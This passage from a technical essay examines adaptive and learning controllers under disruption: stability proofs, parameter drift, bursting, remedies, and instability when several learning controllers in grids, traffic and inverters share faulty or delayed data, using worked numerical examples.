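An update rule can make a working system unstable. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that the MIT rule, which raised the battery's K in an earlier example, does this when the parameters respond too late to the measured error. From the mid-1960s, control theorists therefore started with a quantity that must never grow if the system is to stay stable, then chose an update rule that keeps it from growing.

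### What the theorems promise

The simplest case has one parameter, θ. Let θ* be the unknown value that would give perfect control, e the error between the measured and desired outputs, and φ the data the controller multiplies by θ.

```
error:        de/dt = −e + (θ − θ*)φ
update rule:  dθ/dt = −eφ
quantity:     V = ½e² + ½(θ − θ*)²
result:       dV/dt = −e²
```

The unknown θ* appears in the rate of change of V twice, once through the error and once through the update rule, and the two terms cancel. This leaves a rate of change of −e², so V falls whenever the error is nonzero and never grows. Both the error and the distance from θ to θ* therefore stay bounded.

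The general theorem, as Annaswamy and colleagues state it, covers many parameters and any starting point. Under it, the errors stay bounded, and if the data φ are also bounded, the tracking error goes to zero. A matching 1981 result covers controllers that update in steps.

Neither theorem guarantees that θ reaches θ*, because V stops falling whenever e is zero, whatever the value of θ. Annaswamy and Fradkov treat this as a strength, because a controller that had to learn the true parameters before it could behave safely would be of little use in real time.

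A bounded error can still be large. Suppose the error starts at zero and θ is off by 3. Then V starts at 4.5, and the proof guarantees only that the error never exceeds 3, not that it will be small by any particular time. In a grid, even a modest error can do permanent damage. The battery controller's target of 780 megawatts per line is only 20 megawatts below the limit. A controller could satisfy the theorem and still black out the city before its error converges to zero, because the theorem assumes that the system keeps running.

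### Assumptions that a disruption breaks

The proofs depend on conditions that are reasonable on an ordinary day. The first four conditions in this table come from Annaswamy and Fradkov's account of the basic theorems, and the last three are implicit in the equations.

| Assumption | How a disruption can break it |
|---|---|
| The designer knows the system's order, meaning how many independent quantities (speeds, stored energies) describe its state | Part of the grid separates, and generators that used to move together swing against each other |
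| The designer knows the delay between action and effect | Congested links slow the telemetry |
| The designer knows whether more control action raises or lowers the output | Power on a line reverses direction |
| Cancelling the system's own response never requires an ever-growing action | Load shifts to a hydroelectric plant, whose output dips briefly when its gates open |
| The true parameters are constant | Each lost line changes them |
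| There are no disturbances | The event is one |
| The equipment can deliver any action the controller chooses | The battery reaches its maximum output |

Some of these failures do more harm to the theory than others. A single jump in the true parameters does fairly little, because the theorem holds from any starting point and the proof can restart with a larger V. In a cascade, however, the jumps may come faster than V can fall. When Annaswamy and colleagues cap the control action to account for equipment limits, they can guarantee bounded behaviour only if the system starts inside a certain region, and a severe event is most likely to push it outside.

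The proof no longer holds if a disturbance v enters the error equation, because the last line becomes dV/dt = −e² + ev. V then rises whenever the error is smaller than the disturbance and has the same sign. If v is 0.1 and the error stays at 0.05, V grows by 0.0025 per unit of time. Since the error isn't growing, all of the increase goes into θ, which moves away from its good value while performance looks acceptable. This is called parameter drift, and the basic update rule doesn't limit how far it goes.

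### What calm data cannot teach

Parameters drift because the data leave them free to. To identify several parameters, a controller needs data that vary in as many independent ways. The formal condition is persistent excitation: for some window length T and some positive number α,

```
∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ  ≥  α I      over every window from t to t + T
```

Here φ is a list with one entry per parameter, and I is the identity matrix. The condition requires that, for every direction, φ has a noticeable component in that direction at some point in every window. In the basic linear setting, this is necessary and sufficient for the estimates to reach the true values. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of data that fail the condition. If the two entries of φ are sin t and −sin t, both vary continually but always in opposition, so the controller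 can learn the difference between its two parameters but nothing about their sum.

Good control tends to remove excitation, because an effective controller holds the output still. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 and called it dual control. In his account, an ideal controller would both probe the system to learn it and act cautiously to keep it steady. Most adaptive controllers are not designed to balance the two.

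### A drift and a burst, in numbers

Brian Anderson described what can follow in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985): long quiet periods interrupted by bursts, short spells of large errors that then die away. Annaswamy and Fradkov retell his example with unspecified coefficients. With numbers filled in, the system and its controller are

```
system:      y(k+1) = 1.2 y(k) + u(k)
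controller:  u(k)   = −θ1 y(k) + θ2
together:    y(k+1) = (1.2 − θ1) y(k) + θ2
```

The target for y is 1. Without control, y grows by 20 per cent a step. With the true parameters, θ1 = 1.2 and θ2 = 1.0, y equals 1 at the next step whatever its previous value.

Any other pair with θ2 = θ1 − 0.2 also holds y at 1, including θ1 = 2.3 and θ2 = 2.1. Each step multiplies a deviation from 1 by 1.2 − θ1, so the system is stable only while θ1 lies between 0.2 and 2.2. At θ1 = 2.3 the multiplier is −1.1, so a deviation flips sign and grows by 10 per cent a step. As long as y is exactly 1, an observer cannot tell from y whether the pair is stable.

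The update rule, a standard one, compares the action the controller took with the action its parameters would have chosen if the target had been the y that actually followed.

```
miss = θ2 × (1 − y(k+1))
step = 0.1 × miss / (1 + y(k)² + y(k+1)²)
θ1   = θ1 − step × y(k)
θ2   = θ2 + step × y(k+1)
```

Near the target, y(k) and y(k+1) are both about 1, so the rule changes θ1 and θ2 by nearly equal and opposite amounts. This corrects their difference quickly but barely changes their sum. Drift from the good pair to the bad pair changes only the sum.

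A very small disturbance can cause that drift. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that if excitation is weak, a disturbance can steer the estimates of a wide class of update rules to any chosen wrong value, however small the bound on the disturbance. Applied here, his method uses a disturbance 1.1 times the size of each change in y and opposite in sign. The disturbed data then fit θ1 = 2.3 and θ2 = 2.1 perfectly. If the target varies slightly, so that y changes by 0.01 a step, the disturbance never exceeds 0.011, about one per cent of the target.

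At that level of movement, each step closes roughly one part in 600,000 of the remaining gap. With one update a second, θ1 takes about seventeen days to pass 2.2 and then approaches 2.3. Control would appear to improve throughout to an engineer who tested the response every day. While the disturbance lasts, a deviation shrinks to about half its size per step under the original parameters and vanishes in one step under the drifted ones.

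Then the disturbance stops, and an unrelated event pushes y to 1.1. The table compares three simulations from that point: one with a snapshot of the controller taken before the drift, one with a snapshot taken after it, and one with a controller that keeps learning, starting from the drifted parameters.

| Step | y, early snapshot | y, late snapshot | y, learner in the loop | θ1 of the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
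| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.42 | 2.27 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.64 | 2.16 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 2.08 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 2.74 | 1.16 | 2.01 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 5.53 | 1.03 | 2.00 |

Simulations with the early snapshot show a stable system, so an operator who tested the controller at installation and simulated disruptions with that copy would never see a problem. Simulations with the late snapshot show a system that diverges forever, which is also wrong.

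With learning on, the deviation at first grows by about 16 per cent a step, faster than it would with the frozen controller. Each correction responds to the latest deviation, but the deviation has changed sign by the time the correction takes effect, so the correction increases it. At the worst point y swings between 0.35 and 1.64. These swings provide the excitation that was missing in the calm period. Because y(k) and y(k+1) now differ widely, the two parameters no longer move in step, and both fall. From step 15 on, θ1 stays below 2.2 and the oscillation fades.

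During the burst, the controller adapts only enough to become stable again. Its parameters settle near 2.0 and 1.8, where a deviation still flips sign at each step but shrinks by 20 per cent. The true values are 1.2 and 1.0. The controller is now much closer to the edge of stability than it was when new, so less drift is needed to make it unstable again.

Whether this counts as a recovery depends on what happens at large errors. If protective equipment disconnects the system when y passes 1.5, the system disconnects at step 12 with the learning controller and at step 18 with the frozen one, even though learning would eventually have ended the oscillation.

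It is hard to predict when a burst will occur. Espana and Praly (1993) treat bursts as part of the study of systems whose behaviour depends sensitively on their starting conditions, and link that sensitivity to chaos. A simulation that produces a burst on a certain day is therefore better evidence that a burst can happen than that it will happen on that day.

### Hidden dynamics: the result of Rohrs and colleagues

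The designer in the example above knew the right equation but not the numbers in it. Real systems also contain fast effects that the designer leaves out, such as the lag of a valve or the flexing of a wing. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) studied what these effects do to update rules that theorists had proved stable for systems without them.

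The simulated system had a modelled part that responds over about one unit of time and a well-damped hidden part that is about fifteen times faster. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the measured output and one on the command. With the modelled part alone, the output gain could be arbitrarily large without causing instability. With the hidden part included, the equations limit the output gain to about 17. It started at 0.65 in the simulations.

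The command was a constant 2.0, and a steady ripple of size 0.5 disturbed the output. The output appeared to settle into a small regular oscillation, but the output gain kept climbing until the loop became unstable after hundreds of time units. When the ripple was at the frequency where the system's response lags by half a cycle, the loop became unstable much sooner, in tens of time units. A constant disturbance also destabilised the system, but it had to be larger to do so in a comparable time.

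Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size. Filtering out nine-tenths of the ripple would therefore delay the failure a hundredfold but not prevent it. A controller can pass a one-hour simulation and still fail after a month. A simulation with a frozen controller won't reveal the fault however long it runs, because, as Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out, this kind of slow drift does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

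Specialists disagreed about the cause. An earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), concluded that the algorithms were unusable in practice because the physical system would eventually become unstable. The published version recommends adaptive control only where something else can guarantee stability, for instance a switch to a known stable backup controller. In both versions the fault lies in the update rule, which multiplies, integrates and multiplies again, so a small persistent error can make the gain grow without limit.

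Karl Johan Åström replied in a commentary printed with the paper. He argued that a constant command carries only enough information to fix one parameter. If a controller adjusts two, they can end up anywhere along a curve, and disturbances push them along it. A slowly varying command would fix both if it were large enough. Where no such command is available, he advised adding perturbations or switching off the adaptation.

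The two explanations are compatible, and Rohrs and colleagues accepted part of Åström's. They added that the excitation must be at low frequency, since one of the failures they reported came from a large, fast-varying command, which counts as excitation by the usual definition. A grid disruption therefore can't be relied on to cure drift, even though it brings plenty of variation, because nobody chooses the frequency of that variation and some of it will fall at frequencies where the designer's model is least accurate.

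Engineers no longer take the result as evidence against adaptive control as a whole. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) lists it with the MIT rule and bursting among failures that now have explanations and remedies. *Challenges of adaptive control* also treats these three as explained and remedied, and distinguishes them from difficulties intrinsic to virtually any adaptive algorithm.

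### Changes to the update rule, and what they cost

Most remedies alter the update rule so that it ignores or resists weak evidence. A dead zone stops all learning while the error is below a threshold. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.02 would have blocked every update during the seventeen days, and θ1 would have stayed at 1.2. However, a dead zone also prevents the controller from correcting real errors smaller than the threshold. The designer also has to know in advance how large the disturbances will be, which is least likely in an unprecedented event.

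Leakage constantly pulls parameters towards a default value, so they cannot drift far from it without continual evidence. It also pulls on parameters that are correct. The battery controller that had raised K from 0.8 to 2.2 after an earlier incident would gradually lose that increase in quiet weather. If the leak closed one per cent of the remaining gap to 0.8 each day, K would fall below the safe value of 2 in about sixteen days. Cao and colleagues also cite earlier demonstrations that bursts occur with or without leakage when excitation is missing.

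Projection, which *SafeAdapt* applies with its box, confines the parameters to a set that the designer chose. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that, for linear systems in which sensors measure every relevant quantity, projection protects against hidden dynamics whatever state the system starts in. In the worked example, a cap of 2.0 on θ1 rules out the burst because it keeps the multiplier from falling below −0.8. But the cap suits only the system the designer had in mind. If a disruption raises the coefficient from 1.2 to 3.2, every θ1 below 2.2 is unstable, and the cap keeps the controller in that range. A larger set avoids this but allows bursts again. Tsakalis proved that the worst burst is proportional to the size of the set and does not shrink with the disturbance, because under a smaller disturbance the parameters only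 have to drift for longer before the burst.

Tsakalis also compared remedies on one simulated system. Each cycle of the simulation had 85 time units with a tiny command and a bounded disturbance, then 15 with a command of 1 and no disturbance.

| Update rule | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Large bursts at the start of the 15-unit phases, which did not disappear with time | None in ordinary accuracy |
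| Dead zone of 0.6 | Much smaller bursts | Peak error of nearly 2 while the command was 1 |
| Estimate taken from the centre of the set that the data still allow | Steady error of about 0.2 | More computation, and the disturbance bound must hold at every instant |
| Ordinary rule, with a set that shrinks as data rule values out | First transient as bad as with the fixed set, then good accuracy and small bursts | The same bound, and a restart if the data contradict it |

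The last rule learned most during the large early burst. When Tsakalis reversed the order of the phases, no such burst occurred, the controller ruled out fewer values, and small errors persisted for longer. All of these results assume that the true parameters are constant. If the parameters change slowly while excitation is weak, the controller cannot detect the change even without a disturbance, and the error appears when the data next vary. Tsakalis proved that dead zones do not solve this problem. Losing a transmission line on a night when little power flows would be an example.

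Deliberate excitation addresses the cause by making the data informative. It works if the excitation exceeds the largest disturbance by a sufficient factor, so the amount required rises during an event. Glushchenko and Lastochkin (2022), in *Exponentially Stable Adaptive Control Under Semi-PE Condition*, note that the added signals can damage actuators, use more energy and push equipment outside its normal operating range. Few grid operators would agree to add such signals to a network that has already lost two lines.

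An analyst who runs the learner in the loop needs to model these modifications as well as the basic rule. If the model leaves out a dead zone, its parameters will drift in ways the real controller's don't. Leaving out leakage will make the simulated controller retain what it has learned for longer than the real one does.

### Learning only what the data support

More recent methods learn what they can from incomplete excitation. Cao and colleagues define partial persistent excitation, in which the data vary in some directions but not in others. Their algorithm identifies the excited directions from the data. Without noise, the error in those directions shrinks exponentially. With noise, the estimate approaches a least-squares fit that gives older data less weight. In the worked example, the algorithm would learn the difference between θ1 and θ2 from calm data but have no basis for changing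 their sum, which is what drifted.

It is difficult to decide what counts as excited. The target's half-per-cent wobble technically makes the data exciting in both directions, so an exact test for missing directions would find none, even though the disturbed data fit the wrong parameters perfectly. Glushchenko and Lastochkin therefore treat a direction as absent when its excitation falls below a threshold. Setting this threshold, like setting a dead zone, requires some idea of how large the disturbances will be. Their controller keeps all signals bounded even with no excitation. Under partial excitation, the tracking error goes to zero and the parameters approach values indistinguishable from the true ones on the available data.

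Cao and colleagues also let several estimators share what they learn. Each learns the directions its own sensor excites and takes the rest from its neighbours, so an estimator that measures a single line could learn about the whole network. This requires working communication links, and the demonstrations are numerical examples of identifying a system, not of controlling one through a disruption.

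### From a few gains to deep networks

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the unknown parameters enter the equations linearly, as θ1 and θ2 do above. The last-layer weights of a neural network also enter linearly if the other layers stay fixed, so the proofs carry over to that case. Annaswamy and Fradkov found very few results for networks that also adjust their inner layers. The inner weights enter nonlinearly, so the cancellation that made V fall no longer works. For some networks of restricted form, a more elaborate rule than the usual gradient step restores a guarantee, but the theory does not cover deep networks in general.

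Another approach trains a second network to serve as V and then checks that V always falls. The check must cover every state the system might reach, because even a small violation can invalidate the proof. A disruption is likely to push the system into states that nobody checked.

Excitation is a further obstacle. A single reading can determine at most one combination of parameters, so identifying N parameters takes at least N readings in every window. The 105 readings per instrument from the last minutes of a cascade like that of 2003 could determine at most 105 parameters. A model with a million weights that predicts one instrument would need at least a million readings, which take 46 days to collect at four-second intervals. Large networks can still predict well without unique weights, just as the controller in the worked example performed well without true parameters. The example also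 shows the risk, since many sets of weights may give the same predictions on calm data but different ones for the first large deviation.

Annaswamy and Fradkov report few stability proofs for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and all of them require additional assumptions. Annaswamy and colleagues' two-loop design avoids this problem because only its inner controller adapts. Their guarantee covers that controller when sensors measure every relevant quantity and the unknown effects enter through the same channel as the control action. It does not cover a network that keeps training during the disruption.

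## Several controllers adapting to the same disruption

Stability proofs for a single adapting controller treat its surroundings as having fixed, if unknown, parameters. In a power grid or a road network, those surroundings often include other controllers that are also learning. When one changes its parameters, the readings the others learn from change too. An update rule that is safe while neighbouring controllers stay fixed can therefore become unsafe when they adapt at the same time. This problem, called non-stationarity, is central to multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn in a shared environment.

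### Eight batteries and one error

Suppose the city has N batteries with different owners. Each battery's controller has one parameter, a standing discharge in megawatts, and all the controllers read the same error e, the amount by which the flow per line exceeds its target. At each update, a controller raises its standing discharge by 0.6e. With two lines in service, that lowers the flow per line by 0.3e. If all N controllers update together, the next error is

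```
e(t+1) = (1 − 0.3N) e(t)
```

The table starts from an error of 100 megawatts.

| Learning controllers | Multiplier | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all frozen) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 70 | 49 | 34 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −20 | 4 | −0.8 |
| 6 | −0.8 | −80 | 64 | −51 |
| 8 | −1.4 | −140 | 196 | −274 |

Four learners together correct for 120 per cent of the error, which leaves a fifth of it with the opposite sign. Eight correct for 240 per cent, and the error grows. The error settles only if 0.3N is below 2, which allows at most six learners. Real batteries would eventually reach their maximum output, which would stop the growth, but the lines would probably have tripped by then.

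If each of the eight owners tests its own controller in a simulation that freezes the other seven, the error shrinks by 30 per cent per update in every test. All eight controllers therefore pass, even though the fleet as a whole fails.

Testing the whole fleet on an ordinary day can also mislead. With three lines in service, the same update removes only 0.2e, so the multiplier for eight learners is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the error shrinks toward zero. Losing a line increases the effect of each megawatt and changes the multiplier to −1.4, which makes the fleet unstable even though no update rule has changed.

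Late readings lower the limit further. If each reading is one step old, the equation becomes

```
e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.3N e(t−1)
```

and the controllers correct an error that their previous updates have already partly removed. Stability now requires 0.3N to be below 1. With three learners, the error swings up and down about every six updates and takes about thirteen to halve. With four, which were comfortably stable on fresh readings, the swings grow by about 10 per cent per update.

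### Counting the learners and timing their updates

A simulation of this fleet therefore needs the number of learners, their telemetry delay and the timing of their updates. The number of learners can be hard to establish. If one vendor computes a correction centrally and installs it in eight batteries, there is one algorithm, but its correction has eight times the effect. If the vendor divides the correction by eight, the error falls by a safe 30 per cent per update. If every vendor divides its correction by the number of batteries in its own fleet, N is the number of vendors.

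Shared software also tends to synchronise updates. A dead zone keeps a whole fleet from learning in calm conditions, so when a line fails, every controller with the same threshold starts learning at once. Giving the simulated controllers random starting times could hide an instability that the real fleet has.

A simulator can make controllers take turns by accident. This happens if its code loops through the controllers and recalculates the grid after each one, whether or not the real controllers take turns. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) shows how much the order can matter. It studies two learners with opposed goals, each adjusting a strategy in proportion to the other's. In its illustration, where each learner has a step size of one half, updating together would move them about 12 per cent further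 from equilibrium every round, but when they take turns they circle the equilibrium indefinitely within a fixed range. A simulation with the wrong order would therefore get the outcome wrong.

### More drivers, more learners

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analyse a very large population of drivers who choose every day between two routes. The cost of each route rises in proportion to its traffic, and after each day every driver becomes more likely to take the route that cost less. Let b be the share of drivers on the first route at equilibrium, and let a be the total demand multiplied by a term that grows with the learning rate. Near the equilibrium, each day multiplies any deviation by

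```
1 − a × b(1−b)
```

This has the same form as the battery equation, with a × b(1−b) in place of 0.3N and the same limit of 2. For two identical routes, b is 0.5, so the traffic settles as long as a is no more than 8. At a = 12, the share on the first route alternates daily between about 7 and 93 per cent, and the average cost is about 74 per cent above the optimum. As demand grows further, the average cost approaches twice the optimum. If the routes differ, high enough demand produces chaos, in which the daily traffic is sensitive to the starting split.

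With slower learning, this happens only at higher levels of demand, but it still happens. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends the result to a wider family of learning rules. The time-averaged flow on each route still converges exactly to its equilibrium value, even when the dynamics are chaotic. An analyst who saves only the average flows from a simulation would therefore wrongly conclude that the drivers had settled down.

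Small steps prevent this kind of overshoot, but learners with conflicting goals can fail to settle even when every step is tiny. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) studies p players who learn to play games with randomly generated payoffs. Each player's memory fades at a rate α, and β sets how strongly remembered payoffs affect the next choice. When the players' payoffs are unrelated, learning settles on a single outcome only if α/β exceeds √(2.72(p−1)). That threshold is about 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten, so for a given β, larger groups must forget faster to settle. The formula assumes each player has very many possible actions. Simulations with two to five players broadly agreed with the theory, most closely for two.

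Random payoffs are a poor model of batteries that are all controlled to produce the same flow. When players' interests were aligned, Sanders and colleagues found no chaos. With slow forgetting, play settled into one of several stable outcomes, depending on where the players started. The unstable cases are more relevant to competing owners, such as those whose batteries trade against each other for profit.

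### When taking turns helps

If the eight batteries update one after another, each with a fresh reading, every turn multiplies the error by 0.7. A full round leaves about 6 per cent of the error, and a round with more batteries would leave even less. The benefit depends on telemetry being faster than the turns. If each reading is a full round old, four batteries taking turns settle but five do not, barely better than the limit of three for simultaneous updates.

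*Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which even perfect individual learning fails. Three programs each measure the same quantity with their own noisy instrument and multiply the reading by a gain. The team's estimate is the average of the three results. The best gain for all three is 6/7, or about 0.86. If two gains are fixed, the best value for the third is 2 minus two-thirds of their sum. If all three gains start at zero and the programs all switch to their best values at once, the gains go to 2, then −0.67, then 2.89, and their distance from 0.86 grows by a third each time. If the programs switch one at a time, the gains converge.

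Nekoei and colleagues prove that this holds generally for teams with a single shared, bounded reward. Each program updates while the others stay fixed and never makes the result worse, so the team's performance never falls. It may stop improving at a point where no program can raise it by changing alone, even though a joint change would. The proof requires each program to find its exact best response, which a neural network learning from noisy data cannot do.

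Turn-taking is slow because most controllers are idle at any moment. Nekoei and colleagues therefore let one controller learn fast while the rest learn slowly, and rotate the fast role. They tested this on 12 cooperative tasks, including simulated battles and warehouse robots, and reported scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.534 to 0.599 for one standard algorithm and from 0.363 to 0.404 for another. Part of the gain may come from extra tuning, since the new method has three settings to adjust and the old one has one. When both versions of the second algorithm got 50 tuning trials each, the new one scored higher on 7 of 10 tasks. None of the tasks involved a disruption.

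Two studies of voltage control reach a related conclusion without requiring a schedule. *Dynamic Power Distribution System Management With a Locally Connected Communication Network* (2018) proves that areas of a grid updating at different times still converge if each one updates at least once in every T steps and the step size stays below a limit. In *Decentralized Dynamic Optimization for Power Network Voltage Control* (2016), differences in speed between devices do not change the permitted step size, because the voltage at each device already reflects what all the others have done and no controller has to wait for a message. Similarly, in the battery model, if six learners can safely update together on fresh readings, any smaller group of them can too. Irregular timing does little harm when readings are fresh and the total correction is below the limit.

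### Cars that learn their routes

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) tests simultaneous learning in a traffic simulator. Every day, 22 simulated human drivers choose between a short route, where they must give way at a junction, and a longer one with priority. After 200 days, they have all settled on the short route, and their trips average 53.1 seconds. When a self-driving car replaces one of them, every algorithm tested quickly learns to take the short route too.

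Psarou and colleagues then replaced ten drivers at once with learning cars and ran seven learning algorithms for 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years. Two algorithms found the short route, with average trips of 54 and 57 seconds. The other five kept choosing routes almost at random, and trips averaged 67 to 72 seconds. The twelve remaining human drivers also lost time, although they had not changed their behaviour. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learning cars. When the humans could also switch routes in a further run, the two successful algorithms ended up in a worse equilibrium, with trips of 70 and 72 seconds.

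The layout exaggerates the effect, because one car trying the priority route can hold up a queue of cars on the other route. The experiment also has no outside disruption, so it shows how learners disturb a calm system but not how they would handle a road closure.

A follow-up by Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested coordination through the reward, which for each learning car counted both its own travel time and the delay it caused others. On a similar two-route network, human drivers' average travel time fell from between 64 and 70 seconds to about 51, and most of the learning cars found the best route within a few hundred days. On a model of a real town's road network, where 10 of the 111 vehicles were learning, total travel time fell by only 5 seconds in about 27,500, well within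 the variation between runs.

The delay a car causes is also hard to determine outside a simulator. Psarou and colleagues calculated it by removing each learning car in turn and simulating the whole day again. A car on a real road would need an estimate from some central service, and the benefit would depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

### Traffic signals that recover together

*Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2020) reports an experiment in which simultaneous learning caused much less trouble. The network has 16 traffic signals on a four-by-four grid of one-way streets. Each signal keeps its own table of Q-values and is trained to reduce waiting time at its own junction. During the run, the number of cars entering the network stays the same, but more travel west to east and fewer north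 to south, which is a mild disruption.

Before the change, total waiting time was about 2,200 seconds with fixed-timing signals and about 500 seconds with learning signals. In one experiment, Alegre and colleagues switched learning off in all 16 signals when the change occurred, and waiting time rose quickly and kept oscillating. In another, the signals continued to learn, and those with good sensors soon returned to their earlier performance. Continued learning therefore reduced the effect of the disruption, even with 16 controllers adapting at once.

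Alegre and colleagues judged that the other signals' learning "seemed to be a minor obstacle", and expected the effect to be clearer in more complex settings. They did not test one signal learning with the other fifteen frozen, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the effect was small, a likely reason is that each signal mostly controls its own queue. Its neighbours affect it only through the cars they release, whereas every controller in the battery model corrects the same error in full. An analyst can estimate how strongly controllers are coupled by changing one controller's parameters and measuring how much the other controllers' readings change.

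### Inverters on the same feeder

Voltage control lies between these cases, because inverters on the same local line affect each other strongly if they are close and weakly if they are far apart. Inverters connect solar panels and batteries to the grid and can raise or lower the voltage nearby. Under the common rule, droop control, an inverter responds in proportion to how far its local voltage is from the target. The slope of that response is a gain, and *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (2026) notes that engineers often tune these gains offline and then leave them fixed.

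Inverters can destabilise one another even when their control settings are frozen. *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015) predicts that droop control will be unstable more often on large distribution systems, where each inverter needs a gentler slope. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) adds that giving every inverter the same fixed slope makes instability more likely, so a vendor's default setting could be a hazard. To show that learning caused an oscillation among simulated inverters, an analyst therefore needs an otherwise identical run with all the gains frozen.

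Adaptive controllers can also stop an instability. In *Adaptive Control of Distributed Energy Resources for Distribution Grid Voltage Stability* (2022), some inverters have badly chosen settings that make the voltage oscillate. Adaptive controllers on other equipment gradually shift their own voltage offset or power output until the voltage reaches a range in which the faulty inverters are stable again. This damped the oscillations in simulations that included a standard test network with 8,500 nodes. The faulty inverters' settings do not change, which makes adapting to them easier than adapting to devices that are also adjusting.

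The 2026 paper on gain learning deals with that harder case. Each inverter's controller updates its own gain in small steps, using only local measurements and no communication with the others. Earlier work showed that such local learning can match a centrally computed update only if the network has a particular structure. Because a line failure may remove that structure, a simulation of the method should include one.

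Without that structure, the controllers need some information about each other. *Decentralized Voltage Control with Peer-to-peer Energy Trading in a Distribution Network* (2022) proposes that households learning to trade power can get this information from past market prices and a shared penalty for voltage violations. Both signals reflect what the other households are doing, so their behaviour is easier to predict. But a shared signal also pushes all the learners to adjust at once, as the common error did for the eight batteries, so their combined step size still has to stay below the limit.

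## Learning from faulty or late sensor data

The eight batteries destabilised the flow even though their meters were accurate. In a disruption some meters may also be wrong, and a learning controller uses each reading both to choose its next action and as data for its update rule. If a false reading reaches only the policy, it causes one bad action, and the error ends with the next good reading. If the update rule also stores the false reading, it influences every later update that uses the stored data, and the policy can stay wrong after the meter has recovered.

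A controller can keep performing badly after a fault ends even if its policy has not changed. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes robots whose frozen policies turn camera images and instructions into movements. The experimenters locked a joint for some number of steps, released it and let the robot continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot finished its task, because it had moved into positions unlike those its policy was trained on. In a power grid, a battery drained during a fault would likewise hurt performance afterward, even if the controller had not changed. To separate this effect from the effect of learning, an analyst can start paired runs from the state at the end of the fault, one with the controller's current parameters and one with its parameters from before the fault. Any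 difference between the runs then comes from what the controller learned.

Learned changes can also fade. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) adds an online correction to a frozen policy. It reports that, on simulated robots, the corrected policy beat the frozen policy alone for every fault type and severity tested, and that the correction died away quickly once the fault ended. The faults were not specifically false readings, so the result doesn't show that a correction learned from a broken meter would fade as quickly.

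### Six kinds of fault

Suppose a controller tries to remove an error e in one move:

```
move = −e / b̂
```

Here b is the change in the error per unit of movement, and b̂ is the controller's learned estimate of b. For the city battery with two lines in service, b is 0.5, because cutting the battery's discharge by one megawatt adds half a megawatt to each line. If b̂ equals b, one move removes the whole error. To relearn b̂, the controller divides the change in its reading by the size of its move.

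| Fault in the readings | How a disruption can cause it | Effect on a frozen controller | Effect on a controller that relearns b̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | A communication device repeats its last value | It repeats the same move | b̂ falls towards zero and the moves grow |
| Missing | A substation loses power, and software fills the gap with zeros | It stops acting | It stops acting and keeps its current b̂ |
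| Biased | Heat or damage shifts an instrument's zero point | It holds the wrong flow | It holds the same wrong flow |
| Wrongly scaled | A very large current saturates a sensor, which then reads low | It corrects too little | It compensates |
| Late | A communication link fills up | It corrects errors that it has already partly removed | It may also record incomplete responses and overshoot |
| Deliberately false | An intruder alters the data | It acts wrongly during the intrusion | It may act wrongly afterwards as well |

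If software replaces a missing reading with zero, the controller's last move appears to have succeeded completely. If the previous reading was r, the move was −r/b̂ and the reading appears to have changed by −r. Dividing that change by the move gives b̂ again, so the missing reading appears to confirm the current estimate whether or not it is right. A constant bias cancels out of the change between two readings, so it affects b̂ only when it first appears. Learning therefore neither removes a bias nor makes it worse.

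A stuck reading does more damage. Suppose the meter sticks at 40 megawatts above target, b̂ starts at the correct 0.5, and the controller averages its old estimate with each fresh one. It discharges an extra 80 megawatts, but the reading doesn't change, so the fresh estimate is zero and b̂ halves. Its next two increases are 160 and 320 megawatts. In the earlier example, the battery's update rule reduced K when the meter stuck, so the battery did too little. The same fault can make a controller too weak or too strong, depending on its update rule.

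If the meter recovers after the third move, b̂ is 0.0625, and the first correction turns any error into one seven times as large with the opposite sign. A real battery would reach its maximum output before the error grew that large. The large response also raises the next estimate to 0.28, and from then on each move shrinks the error. A frozen controller would have needed only one move to recover.

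### Halved readings and incomplete responses

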